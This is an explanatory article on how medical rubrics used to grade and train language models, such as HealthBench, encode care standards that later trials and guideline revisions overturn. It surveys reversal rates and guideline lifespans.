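# Out-of-date medical standards in rubric rewards: medical reversals, guideline revisions and the upkeep of criteria

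## What does a medical rubric fix at the moment it is written?

A medical rubric is a list of criteria for marking answers to a health question. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rely on rubrics because most questions from patients and doctors have no single correct answer to check against. Two good answers to someone with a week-old headache may hardly share a sentence. A rubric divides the overall judgement of an answer into smaller statements, each simple enough for a grader to mark as met or not met. Researchers first used rubrics to test models and now also use them to train models.

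Each criterion records what its writer considered good care when writing it. Trials later overturn accepted treatments and professional bodies revise their advice, but the criterion stays the same until somebody edits it. How much this matters depends on how the criterion counts toward the score and what kind of statement it makes.

### Points, grader and score

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, define a rubric for a given question as a set of criteria, and the score of an answer as the weighted sum of the verdicts on them. In medicine the weights are usually points. The best-known medical set is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in May 2025. Its criteria carry between −10 and +10 points: positive points for content that a good answer should have, negative points for errors and dangerous advice. The grader is itself a language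 model, which reads the answer and gives each criterion a yes or a no. The score is then

score = (points of every criterion the answer meets) ÷ (sum of the positive points in the rubric).

Negative points appear only above the line, so an answer that does everything right and nothing wrong scores 1.

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give an example from their test of a clinical assistant called DR. INFO. A doctor writes that a patient with haemophilia is bleeding into a joint and that the blood pressure keeps falling even after replacement of the missing clotting factor. Under the four criteria, an answer earns 10 points for telling the doctor within the first sentence or two to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation and 8 for recommending clotting factor with a specific dose; it loses 10 if it never directs the doctor to emergency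 help. The assistant recommended fluids, discussed clotting factor without a dose and did not mention calling anyone, so it earned 7 − 10 = −3 points out of a possible 25, or −0.12. If it had opened with the call for help, it would have earned 20 more points, for a total of 17, or 0.68, because two criteria covered that call.

Accounts differ on what happens to a negative score. Ravichandran and colleagues raise it to zero for each answer. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), which adapts part of HealthBench for Japan and follows the original paper's method, leaves the scores of single answers unchanged and limits only a model's average to the range from 0 to 1. Raising each negative score to zero gives a dangerous answer the same score as a merely useless one, whereas limiting only the average lets the dangerous answer lower the model's result further.

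The formula also shows that a rubric fixes more than facts. The points fix priorities. In the haemophilia case, a dose is worth slightly more than fluids and slightly less than a call for help. The list of criteria fixes what can earn points, so good advice that no criterion covers earns nothing. If a better treatment appears a year later, an answer gains no points for recommending it, even if no criterion is wrong.

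### From score to reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. When answers are graded against a rubric, the rubric score is the reward. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a small model write 16 answers to each question and a second model grade each one against that question's rubric. They then used an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which makes answers more probable if their reward is above the group's average and less probable if it is below. The process repeats over thousands of questions. Many versions also subtract a penalty when the model drifts too far from its starting point, as in the objective Shan and Shao give. The only medical information in this loop comes from the criteria and whatever the grader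 happens to know, so the criteria are in effect the definition of good care that the model learns.

Rubrics used in training do shape a model's answers. Gunjal and colleagues trained one version of their model on HealthBench questions, with a grader that used the physicians' own rubrics to give each answer a single overall rating. On 1,000 held-out questions, it scored 34.8%, against 23.9% for a version whose grader rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Other groups have also trained on HealthBench. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes training on 4,000 of its questions and testing on the remaining 1,000, and the experiments in *RubricsTree* (2026) train on a subset of its conversations. OpenAI built HealthBench as a test, but because it is now also used for training, an old criterion in it can alter a model's advice as well as its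 score.

### HealthBench

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations. Some are a single message and others run for several turns, but all end with a message that the model must answer. The users include laypeople and health professionals. OpenAI sorted the conversations into seven themes, including emergency referrals, global health, responding under uncertainty and asking for missing context. Each criterion belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following.

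*Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (2025) gives 48,562 criteria by 262 physicians, whereas Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, counted 57,237, or about 11 for each question. The lower figure probably leaves out repeats, because some criteria recur very often. OpenAI's physicians wrote 34 "consensus" criteria in advance and attached each one to a conversation only where at least two in three clinicians judged it relevant. These 34 appear 8,053 times and make up 14.1% of Farrow and colleagues' total. The other 49,184 criteria (85.9%) are question-specific, meaning that a physician wrote each one for a single conversation.

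The split matters as the criteria age because someone could reread 34 sentences in an afternoon, but not 49,184. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 cases, has a similar split to HealthBench's. It has 75,000 criteria, counting repeats, and about 42% of them belong to a single case. Many of these case-specific criteria contain drugs and doses, laboratory thresholds or guideline citations.

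### What stands behind a criterion

A physician who writes "recommends drug X" in a rubric is making a claim about the standard of care, meaning what competent clinicians should do for a given patient at a given time. No single document contains this standard, so clinicians piece it together from their training, their colleagues and, especially for common conditions, clinical practice guidelines, which are recommendations published by professional societies or public bodies.

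Guideline panels base their recommendations on studies. In a randomized trial, researchers assign treatments at random, so the groups differ on average only in treatment, and a difference in outcome can reasonably be attributed to it. In an observational study, researchers follow patients whose treatment they did not assign, and the comparison may mislead because, for example, healthier patients may have been the ones who got the new drug. In a systematic review, researchers gather all the studies on one question using a search method stated in advance, assess their quality and, where possible, pool their results.

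Levels of evidence are ratings of how far to trust medical findings. The most widely used system, GRADE, has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for problems such as bias, inconsistent results or small numbers, and occasionally raise it. A panel separately labels its recommendation strong or weak. Strength and certainty usually go together, though panels sometimes make strong recommendations on low-certainty evidence.

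A rubric keeps little of this information. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark with rubrics drawn from guidelines, criticises HealthBench for having no formal link between its criteria and the hierarchy of evidence. The criticism comes from a competitor, but HealthBench's scoring formula supports it, because a criterion worth 5 points counts the same whether it rests on several large trials or on one physician's habit. This makes it harder to tell which criteria are likely to go out of date, since a recommendation based on weak evidence is, other things being equal, more likely to be overturned by a good trial.

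### Which criteria are exposed to time

Criteria differ a great deal in how soon new evidence could spoil them. The examples in this table are inventions, one for each kind.

| Kind of criterion | Invented example | What would make it out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Drug choice | "Recommends metformin as the first drug for newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes" | A trial or guideline that favours another drug |
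| Dose | "Gives 4 g a day as the most paracetamol a healthy adult should take" | A new safety limit |
| Threshold | "Advises a blood-pressure target below 140/90" | A panel's decision to move the target |
| Screening age | "Tells a woman at average risk to begin mammograms at 50" | A new starting age |
| Emergency advice | "Tells a person with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance before anything else" | Very little |
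| Communication and format | "Explains the test result in words a layperson would understand" | Nothing in medicine |
| Asking for context | "Asks which medicines the patient already takes" | Nothing in medicine |

The first four kinds are highly exposed. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reproduces part of a HealthBench question from an emergency physician. An answer violates one of the question's criteria if it claims that vasopressin should replace epinephrine (adrenaline). Both drugs raise blood pressure, and doctors have used both in cardiac arrest. The American Heart Association's 2010 resuscitation guidelines allowed a dose of vasopressin in place of the first or second dose of epinephrine, and its 2015 update removed the option. A careful physician writing a cardiac-arrest rubric in 2012 could therefore have accepted a substitution that would now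 be marked as an error.

Emergency advice falls in between, though much nearer the stable end. The instruction to call for help hardly changes, but advice on what a bystander should do until help arrives does, and so does the number of hours a stroke patient has to reach hospital for a given treatment. The haemophilia rubric mixes stable and changeable criteria within one question. Its 10 points for calling for help should last for decades, while its 8 points for a specific dose of clotting factor depend on current dosing practice and products.

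Hisada and colleagues' adaptation of a rubric for Japan is a partial check on this sorting, because moving a rubric to another country exposes many of the same parts as moving it to another year. Their changes included drugs and dosages, laboratory reference ranges, vaccination schedules and the guideline stages for high blood pressure, where they replaced the American stages with the Japanese society's. The overlap is imperfect, since they also had to change the emergency telephone number, which varies by country but almost never by year. The blood-pressure example also shows that two respectable guidelines can differ at the same time, so a conflict with one of them does not prove that a criterion is old.

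The available counts only put bounds on the share of criteria that could go out of date. HealthBench's 34 shared criteria mostly look stable; *RubricsTree* lists emergency referral, responding under uncertainty and avoiding unsafe advice as typical of them. In HealthBench Professional, a later OpenAI set built on clinicians' own chats, *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) classes 150 of 1,135 criteria, or 13%, as not clinical at all, because they concern matters such as formatting or asking for context. Many criteria remain in both sets, but many of those concern explanation, urgency or completeness and contain no drug or number. Results from Farrow and colleagues suggest that exact numbers may be scarce. They planted errors in model answers and looked for criteria that touched the altered content. When they altered a clinical threshold, 88% of the rubrics had no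 such criterion, and when they altered a dose, 72% had none. These percentages concern only the particular number that was changed, so they understate how many criteria contain a number.

Criteria that cannot go out of date, such as "the answer is accurate and follows current guidelines", work badly. Farrow and colleagues took pairs of correct and false answers to medical questions and measured how often the rubric scored the correct one higher, counting a tie as half. On the hardest pairs, a set of detailed, machine-written rubrics reached 0.792, where 0.5 is chance. When they removed the criteria that check specific facts, the figure dropped to 0.662 and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. Gunjal and colleagues likewise found that training with one generic rubric for every question produced a worse model than training with rubrics written for each question. Specific criteria are more useful, but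 their specificity is also much of the reason they go out of date.

A broad criterion such as "follows current guidelines" also depends on a date, even if the rubric doesn't state one. If the rubric does not contain the relevant fact, the grader must rely on its training data, which stop at a cutoff date, so in practice the criterion refers to the guidelines in those data. Farrow and colleagues put 30 real studies, all published after 2024, into answers and asked GPT-4.1 whether the evidence was fabricated. It said yes for 29, sometimes giving as a reason that the study's date lay in the future. The date does not fully explain these errors, since GPT-4.1 also rejected 8 of 10 genuine studies from before 2024.

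### Three dates

Three dates can therefore differ: when the evidence was published, when someone wrote the criterion, and when the model answers a patient. Suppose that a trial of a blood-thinning drug appears in 2021, a physician writes a criterion from it in 2024, and a patient asks a model about the drug in 2027. If the physician relied on a guideline that a newer trial had already contradicted, the criterion was mistaken from the start, and a better review before release could have caught the error. An out-of-date criterion was sound in 2024 but conflicts with accepted evidence or guidance by 2027, so no review in 2024 could have caught the problem.

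When a model writes a rubric from an existing answer, the rubric can be newer than the medical judgement in it. Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o write rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions from reference answers. One rubric, for a question about a patient with severely acidic blood, gives its highest weight to recommending about 150 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours. That number comes from the reference answer, so the judgement dates from that answer, or from whatever its author had read, and not from when GPT-4o wrote the criterion.

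Developers have the least control over the last date. A model goes on answering for as long as people use it, and its answers in the final month reflect criteria that may have been years old when training began. The scoring formula includes points and yes-or-no verdicts but no dates, so a criterion from a superseded guideline counts exactly as much as one from last week.

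## How often is established medical practice later overturned?

A criterion goes out of date when accepted medical practice changes, and researchers have measured one kind of change, called medical reversal. In a reversal, a randomized trial finds that a practice doctors already follow is no better than an earlier or lesser standard of care, which may be an older treatment, a cheaper one or no treatment. Reversal differs from replacement, in which doctors give up something that worked for something that works better. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices* gives examples of both from heart attack care. Tenecteplase replaced alteplase, an older clot-dissolving drug that also worked. The reversed practice was giving drugs such as flecainide to suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack, which turned out to be ineffective or harmful.

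Prasad and Cifu (2011), in *Medical Reversal*, use a stricter definition of reversal, which requires the new trial to be better than its predecessors in its controls, design, size or choice of outcomes. Later counts dropped that requirement, which affects how reliable their totals are.

### Counting reversals

*Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research* (Ioannidis, 2005) compared 49 clinical studies with other research on the same questions that was of comparable size or better controlled. The 49 studies had appeared in leading journals from 1990 to 2003 and had each been cited more than 1,000 times. Of the 45 that claimed a treatment worked, other research contradicted 7 (16%), found a much smaller or narrower benefit for another 7, and supported 20. The remaining 11 had not been properly retested. So 31% of the claims failed or shrank, or 41% of those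 that were properly retested.

In a 2011 research letter, Vinay Prasad, Gall and Cifu classified every original article that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 2009. Prasad, a physician who has led much of the later work counting reversals, explained in Retraction Watch's *So how often does medical consensus turn out to be wrong?* (2011) that his group wanted to know how much of the standard of care is mistaken. According to The Incidental Economist's *How much of what doctors do is wrong?*, 124 of the 212 articles concerned a medical practice, and 16 of those (13%) reversed one. The reversals included tight control of blood sugar in intensive care and routine statins for patients on dialysis. But most of the 124 articles were about new treatments. Only 35 tested something doctors already did, and a little under half of those practices failed. When Ipaktchian (2012) asked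 Ioannidis why, he answered that doctors had adopted many of these practices long ago on thin evidence or none.

*A decade of reversal* (Prasad and colleagues, 2013) covers the same journal from 2001 to 2010, so its total includes the 2009 articles again. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) has the largest count. The team found 3,017 randomized trials of a medical practice in *JAMA* and *The Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and the *New England Journal* from 2011 to 2017. They excluded 1,373 trials of novel practices, meaning those that doctors used only within trials, and 1,229 trials in which an established practice did well or the result was inconclusive. They then looked for a systematic review on each of the remaining 415 tentative reversals and dropped 19 that a review had refuted, which left 396.

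| Count | Period and journals | Studies of a practice | Tested an established practice | Reversals | Share of all studies | Share of established practices tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad, Gall and Cifu | 2009, one journal | 124 | 35 | 16 | 13% | 46% |
| *A decade of reversal* | 2001–2010, one journal | 1,344 | 363 | 146 | 11% | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 2003–2017, three journals | 3,017 | 1,644 | 396 | 13% | 24% |
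| Haslam, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* | 2009–2018, three cancer journals | 1,542 | 495 | 64 | 4% | 13% |

The last two columns measure different things. In the 2019 data, 13% is the share of all trials that ended in a reversal, so it depends heavily on how many trials of new treatments the journals published. Without those 1,373 trials, the same 396 reversals would have made up 24% of the total. That 24% is the rate at which established practices failed when tested in a randomized trial that one of the three journals published. Adding back the 19 reversals that reviews refuted gives 415 of 1,644, or 25%.

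Between the 2013 and 2019 counts, reversals rose from 11% to 13% of all studies but fell from 40% to 24% of tests of established practices. The most likely reason is that the 2019 count defined "established" more broadly, which enlarged the denominator. It accepted regular use anywhere outside trials, including use abroad and for purposes that regulators had not approved. Prasad and colleagues classed 27% of their articles as tests of established practices in 2013, while Herrera-Perez and colleagues classed 54% of their trials that way in 2019. The change of journals and the new restriction to randomized trials may also have contributed. Prasad is an author of all four studies in the table, so even a single research group, using similar methods, has produced shares from 13% to 46%.

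Haslam and colleagues' 4% figure cannot show that most cancer practices in use have evidence behind them, although they read it as a sign of this. Two-thirds of the cancer trials they counted tested new treatments, and a count of trials leaves out practices that nobody has tested.

*Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Gholami, Khan and colleagues, 2021) compared successive editions of guidelines on 129 topics. It counted a reversal only when a newer edition advised against something an older one had recommended and put nothing in its place. It found 11 reversals, in 10 of the 129 topics. This count will lag behind the trials, because it includes a reversal only after a professional society has noticed the evidence and published a new edition.

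*Evidence reversals in primary care research* examined 408 summaries of randomized trials that an alerting service for doctors had issued between 2002 and 2005. Two physicians compared each one with the 2019 entry on the same topic in DynaMed, a reference work for clinicians. Later evidence had reversed 35 of them (9%), or well under 1% a year, while 359 still held and 14 were unclear. The alerting service had chosen trials for relevance and sound method, so these findings were probably less likely to be overturned than the average piece of medical advice.

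### Compression stockings and early delivery

Two trials from the 2019 list show what a reversal does to a criterion.

People who have just had a stroke are prone to clots in the deep veins of the leg, which can travel to the lungs. National stroke guidelines recommended thigh-length compression stockings to prevent these clots, although hardly any trials had looked at patients in the first days after a stroke. In CLOTS 1 (Dennis and colleagues, 2009), patients within a week of a stroke received routine care with or without the stockings, with about 1,260 people in each group. Clots formed in 126 patients with stockings (10%) and 133 without (10.5%). Adverse events affected 64 patients with stockings (5%) and 16 without (1%), or about one extra adverse event for every 26 people who wore them.

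A criterion written by a physician in 2008 that gave 5 points for recommending the stockings after a stroke would have agreed with national guidelines. From 2009 it would have rewarded advice that brings no measurable protection and some harm. A criterion about stockings for other patients would not have been affected, because the trial enrolled only people with a recent stroke.

The other trial concerns pregnant women whose membranes rupture before 37 weeks and before labour begins. Doctors can deliver the baby at once, to limit the time in which an infection might develop, or wait so that the baby can mature. The American and British colleges of obstetricians supported immediate delivery from 34 weeks. In the PPROMT trial, which Morris and colleagues published in 2016, 924 women were in the immediate delivery group and 915 were in the group that waited under observation.

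Sepsis, a dangerous infection, occurred in 2% of the newborns after immediate delivery and in 3% after waiting. The relative risk was 0.8 (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 1.3), which is compatible with immediate delivery halving the infections or raising them by almost a third. A combined measure of illness and death occurred in 8% after immediate delivery and 7% after waiting. The babies whose mothers waited had less trouble breathing and needed a ventilator less often. A 2017 Cochrane systematic review likewise found no clinically important difference in sepsis. It found more breathing trouble, more newborn deaths and more caesareans after early delivery, but fewer infections of the membranes.

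An old criterion that awards points for recommending immediate delivery at 35 weeks would need rewriting. Deducting points for that recommendation instead would not be enough, because waiting also has risks. In both cases, professional bodies backed the older advice, so a reviewer who checked these criteria against the guidance in force before the trials would have approved them.

### Objections to the counts

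Researchers mostly run trials where they have doubts. A reader of Retraction Watch objected that the *New England Journal* is unlikely to publish a debate on whether the heart circulates blood, so the practices tested in its published trials are those most likely to fail. Prasad had already conceded part of this, saying that a convincing reversal usually takes a large randomized trial and that leading journals compete for those, which would inflate the reversal rate. He also saw a bias in the other direction, since researchers test only a fraction of the practices they could at any one time. He concluded that "we don't know" how far the results generalise.

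Funding affects which practices get tested. Of the 396 reversals in the 2019 list, 64% came from trials with no industry funding and 9% from trials funded by industry alone, although industry funded between 35% and 49% of registered trials over a comparable period. A company has little reason to test a product that already sells. Some failures are also missed because their results are unpublished. Haslam and colleagues give the example of olaratumab, a drug for cancers called sarcomas. American regulators approved it in 2016 based on a small trial, and in 2019 a larger trial found no gain in survival. The drug is missing from their list because the journals they searched had not published the larger trial.

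The 13% rate is also easy to misuse. Retraction Watch's article first multiplied it by the four years of medical school to get 52%, close to the old saying that half of what students learn will prove wrong. Retraction Watch corrected the article the same day, after a reader pointed out that the number of studies also quadruples over four years, so the share stays at 13%.

*eLife* published the 2019 count together with the reviewers' comments and the replies of Herrera-Perez and colleagues. The reviewers' strongest criticism was that the definition of a reversal might be too permissive, since nobody had shown that doctors widely used or recommended every practice on the list. Herrera-Perez and colleagues called this a fair point. They had required either a guideline or proof of use outside trials, and acknowledged that actual use might range "from some use to near total use". Some entries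 do seem poorly established, and a physician writing rubrics might never have rewarded them. Examples are wearable activity trackers as an aid to losing weight and vitamin A for newborns in Africa, on which the World Health Organization had said the evidence was insufficient for any recommendation.

The authors said they left out the *BMJ* because they had agreed on three journals with their funder beforehand, and reading those had already taken 7,000 hours. Their decision not to appraise the quality of each trial probably matters more. One reversal on the list, of the sleeping pill zopiclone for older people with insomnia, is based on a trial whose three groups had 18, 16 and 12 patients. In an exchange under the Retraction Watch article, a co-author of the 2011 letter had defended its 16 reversals by saying that the newer trial was typically larger, often larger than all its predecessors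 combined. That defence applies much better to CLOTS 1, which had 2,500 patients, than to the zopiclone trial, which had 46.

"No better than" also covers several different findings. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a trial as negative if it missed its main outcome, which may mean only that the trial was inconclusive. Their list includes a trial of annual mammograms from about the age of 40, with 160,921 women. The relative risk of dying from breast cancer was 0.83, with a confidence interval from 0.66 to 1.04, so the data fit anything from a one-third reduction to a slight increase. They counted this as a reversal of screening for women in their forties. Someone maintaining a rubric might reasonably remove the points for recommending such screening, but would need more evidence before penalising it. Where a trial compared two established treatments, they listed the more expensive one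 as reversed unless it did better, so a "reversed" treatment may be just as good as the cheaper one.

A reversal can also apply to most patients but not all. Doctors gave erlotinib and gefitinib to people with advanced lung cancer after early trials showed a small gain in survival. Haslam and colleagues recount that several later trials found no gain, until further work traced the benefit to tumours with particular changes in the EGFR gene. A criterion that rewards recommending erlotinib for advanced lung cancer without mentioning EGFR is incomplete, but deleting it would also remove correct advice for patients whose tumours have those changes.

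The search for systematic reviews is the best check within the 2019 study. Reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals (53%) and were inconclusive on 109 (28%); the team found no review for the other 78 (20%). Counting only the confirmed reversals, about 13% of the established practices that researchers tested had failed, roughly half the headline share. Conclusive reviews agreed with the trial in 209 of 228 cases. This agreement is limited evidence, because a review could count as confirmation only if it included the trial in question, and a large trial can dominate the pooled result. A fair estimate is therefore that 13% to 25% of established practices failed when one of these three journals published a test of them.

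### From a reversal rate to a criterion

Counts of medical reversals measure how often tested practices fail, so they don't show that up to a quarter of a rubric's criteria will turn out wrong. For a trial to overturn a criterion, the criterion has to recommend something a trial could test, researchers have to test it after the criterion was written, and the practice has to fail. In an invented rubric of 1,000 criteria, suppose 400 recommend a treatment or a test. If researchers run trials of 5% of those over five years, they test 20 and, at a failure rate of 25%, overturn 5. If they test 20% instead, they overturn 20.

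The primary care study avoids this difficulty because it followed findings whether or not anyone tested them again. Its figure of 9% over 12 to 17 years is the most relevant one for a criterion a physician took from a good randomized trial. Criteria with weaker support are probably overturned more often. In Ioannidis's sample, other research contradicted or found a smaller effect for 5 of the 6 claims from studies without randomization, compared with 9 of the 39 from randomized trials. Among the randomized trials, claims from small ones held up least often. Six studies is a very small sample, but the difference is in the direction GRADE would predict. Rubrics usually leave out the evidence rating, so taking the strength of evidence into account would mean tracing each criterion to its source.

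Plausible reasoning cannot replace that rating. In 13 of the 16 reversals from 2009, Prasad, Gall and Cifu identified confidence in the underlying biology as one reason doctors had adopted the practice. But they examined only practices that had failed. It is unknown how many sound treatments began with the same confidence, so a persuasive mechanism cannot be used as a warning sign.

The counts also can't be used to rank specialties by risk of reversal. Cardiovascular disease accounts for 80 of the 396 reversals, more than any other field, but Herrera-Perez and colleagues did not report how many of the established practices tested in the trials they reviewed were cardiovascular. Cardiovascular treatments may be less reliable, or they may be tested more often. Because 92% of the reversals came from trials in high-income countries, they offer little guidance on criteria about care elsewhere,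 which HealthBench includes in its global health theme.

Some criteria will already conflict with a reversal when they are written, and a rate of future reversals does not include them. In the cancer trials, doctors had been using the practice for a median of at least 9 years before the trial that reversed it. Prasad guessed in 2011 that doctors need about a decade to give up a practice after a trial has contradicted it, and a physician may write criteria from habit during that decade.

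The larger omission from reversal counts is the replacement of standard practices by better ones. In the decade that Prasad and colleagues reviewed for the 2013 count, 756 articles reported a new practice that surpassed the standard of care, and 146 reversed an existing one. Once a better treatment exists, a rubric that rewards only the older one ranks answers in the wrong order, even if the older treatment is still acceptable. Replacement could put more criteria out of date than reversal does, even if only a minority of the 756 findings changed what doctors were expected to do.

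## How quickly do guidelines and evidence reviews go out of date?

Counts of medical reversals are a poor guide to how long advice lasts, and they leave out lowered thresholds, new safety warnings and better drugs. Other researchers have measured all these changes together by taking a set of guidelines, evidence reviews or single recommendations and recording how long each item stayed valid. The usual estimate for a whole guideline is five to six years. Estimates for single recommendations, which are closer to what a rubric criterion contains, vary much more, partly because each team defined "out of date" differently.

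### Survival analysis

Survival analysis comes from studies of how long patients live after a diagnosis. Applying it to medical advice requires a starting date, a definition of failure and a date of last check. *Strategies to assess the validity of recommendations* (Martínez García, Sanabria and colleagues, 2013) measured the time from the start of each guideline's literature search to the first study that could trigger an update to the recommendation. If the researchers found no such study when they searched again, they knew only that the recommendation had lasted at least that long, and statisticians call such a case censored.

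Leaving out the censored cases would underestimate how long advice lasts, and treating them as permanent would overestimate it. The Kaplan–Meier method avoids both errors by counting each item only for as long as it was under observation. In an invented example with ten recommendations, one fails at month 6, so 90% are still valid. Observation of two others ends at month 12, which leaves seven, and one of those fails at month 18. Six-sevenths of 90% is 77%, so an estimated 77% last beyond month 18. A simple count of two failures in ten would have given 80%.

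Plotting these percentages against time gives a survival curve. The median survival time is when the curve falls to 50%. Researchers also compare groups by their hazard, the rate at which items that are still valid go out of date. A hazard ratio of 3 means that this rate is three times as high in one group as in the other.

### Whole guidelines

The figure that guideline developers have relied on most comes from *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines* (2001), which examined 17 guidelines that a US government health agency had published and still had in circulation. The researchers searched for new evidence up to March 2000 and wrote to the 170 members of the original panels, of whom 71% replied. They found that seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one and three were still valid, but they could not decide about one. Their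 survival analysis estimated that 10% of guidelines were out of date after 3.6 years and half after 5.8 years (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 6.6). The researchers advised checking every guideline after three years, and the agency's own report, AHRQ (2002), recommended withdrawing almost half of the 17.

Seventeen guidelines from one programme are a small sample, but a British study gave a similar result. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) cites this earlier analysis of guidelines from NICE, which issues national guidance for England. The guidelines had a median lifespan of 60 months, and about 86% were still up to date after three years.

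However, a guideline may contain dozens of recommendations, and a panel can decide that it needs a major update while most of its advice remains sound. So 5.8 years is how long a guideline lasts before it needs reworking, and a typical recommendation in it probably lasts longer.

### Evidence reviews

Guideline panels rely on systematic reviews, which also age. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007) followed 100 reviews published between 1995 and 2005, each about a drug, a device or a procedure. It accepted two kinds of evidence that a review needed updating. The first was that adding newer trials made the pooled result gain or lose statistical significance, or changed the size of the effect by at least half, for a main outcome or for deaths. The second was a marked difference between the review's conclusions and those of newer reviews, guidelines, textbooks or "pivotal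 trials". Shojania (2007) defined a pivotal trial as one at least three times as large as the previous largest, or one published in any of five leading general journals. A fairly small trial in one of those journals could therefore be evidence that a review needed updating, but only if its findings differed in substance from the review's.

By these tests, 57 of the 100 reviews needed updating, and the median survival was 5.5 years (4.6 to 7.6). That is close to the result for guidelines, but the early part of the curve is different. Seven reviews were already out of date when published, 15 were within a year and 23 within two years. Slow publication explains some of this, since the median time between a review's last literature search and its appearance in databases was 1.4 years. A physician who writes a criterion from a review published last month may therefore be relying on a search that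 is more than a year old.

### Single recommendations

Martínez García and colleagues studied individual recommendations because a guideline rarely goes out of date all at once. They drew a random sample of 113 from the 249 recommendations in four Spanish national guidelines, which covered depression, prostate cancer, the prevention of second strokes, and childhood obesity. New searches covering about four years returned 39,136 references, and 25 of the sampled recommendations (22%) had at least one new study that could trigger an update. The share still valid was 92.0% after one year, 85.7% after two, 81.3% after three and 77.8% after four.

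Most of these 25 recommendations had not become wrong. Of the 69 studies that could trigger an update, 46 changed the rating of the evidence behind a recommendation. Only one recommendation, on drug treatment for depression, changed direction. The clinical experts and the methodologist on the team often disagreed about which studies mattered. Their agreement scored between 0.1 and 0.2, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, so different judges might have reached a noticeably different total.

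Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014), in *Durability of Class I American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association Clinical Practice Guideline Recommendations*, looked only at class I recommendations, the two societies' strongest, which doctors should follow. Four reviewers compared every class I recommendation in 11 guidelines published between 1998 and 2007 with the next edition, published between 2006 and 2013. Of 619 recommendations, the guideline panels kept 495 (80%), downgraded or reversed 57 (9%) and left out 67 (11%).

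This before-and-after comparison has no survival curve, and the time between editions varied, so it gives no yearly rate. When a recommendation is missing from the newer edition, the panel may have lost confidence in it, merged it with another or thought it too obvious to repeat. The share that panels openly abandoned is therefore closer to 9% than to 20%. 2 Minute Medicine's *Durability of cardiology clinical practice guidelines varies with level of evidence* notes that other societies may revise on different schedules and by different criteria.

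The fastest turnover on record comes from the pandemic. NICE kept 26 COVID-19 guidelines as living guidelines, with staff searching for evidence every week and revising recommendations one at a time. McFarlane and colleagues followed all 1,182 recommendations from March 2020 to August 2022. By the end, NICE had updated or withdrawn 954 of them, and the median survival before an update or withdrawal was 739 days.

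That median is the time until NICE made any kind of change, not the time until the advice became wrong. Of the 954 changes, 163 were minor, such as a new link or clearer wording. The other 791 were major, but McFarlane and colleagues counted as major any change that followed a new evidence review, even if the advice stayed the same, and any withdrawal or merger into another guideline. More than half of the recommendations (620) were about how to run services during a pandemic. Few rubrics contain criteria like those, and NICE had good reason to drop them once the emergency eased.

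### The BMJ Best Practice count

The newest count comes from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work that doctors consult during clinics. Each of its monographs covers one condition, and its editors revise them continuously. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) compared copies of the US edition from December 2025 and September 2026 to build test questions from whatever had changed. Editors had revised 283 monographs in those nine months, and 140 of them contained at least one substantive clinical change.

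The 140 monographs with changes that would affect a patient make up 49% of the revised monographs and 40% of the 354 in the US collection that the team worked with. The 40% figure is the better measure of how fast the reference work ages, although the paper does not separately give the size of the September copy. The other 143 revisions changed nothing that would affect a patient, so a recent revision date is a poor sign that the advice has changed.

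A language model did the sorting. It received both versions of a monograph, with instructions to list changes in preferred drugs, doses, thresholds, tests, contraindications and similar matters, and to ignore rewording, renumbered citations and differences in units. It then checked each proposed change against the text and web search results. A change stayed on the list only if the two versions would lead a clinician to different decisions. The rules are strict, but specialists did not check each resulting scenario, so the figure of 140 could be too high or too low.

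One of the changes came in 2025, when the American heart societies adopted a new risk calculator. They also lowered the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease at which doctors should start medication for stage 1 hypertension (a reading of 130–139 over 80–89) from 10% to 7.5%. Bergamaschi and colleagues wrote a case about a 57-year-old man with stage 1 hypertension and a risk of 8.4%. The old advice was for him to change his habits without taking medication, and the new advice adds medication. A criterion that rewards "lifestyle changes without medication" is now wrong for him but still right for a man whose risk is 5%. The December 2025 monograph still had the older threshold, so a criterion written from it that month would already have been out of date.

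The figure of 40% in nine months cannot serve as a failure rate for criteria, because a monograph counts as changed if even one of its recommendations changes. Bergamaschi and colleagues extracted 32,621 usable patient scenarios from the US monographs, or about 92 for each, and wrote two to four scenarios per item of advice. A monograph therefore holds perhaps 25 to 45 items. As a rough estimate, if each monograph holds 30 items that change independently, only about 1.7% of items need to change in nine months for 40% of monographs to contain at least one change.

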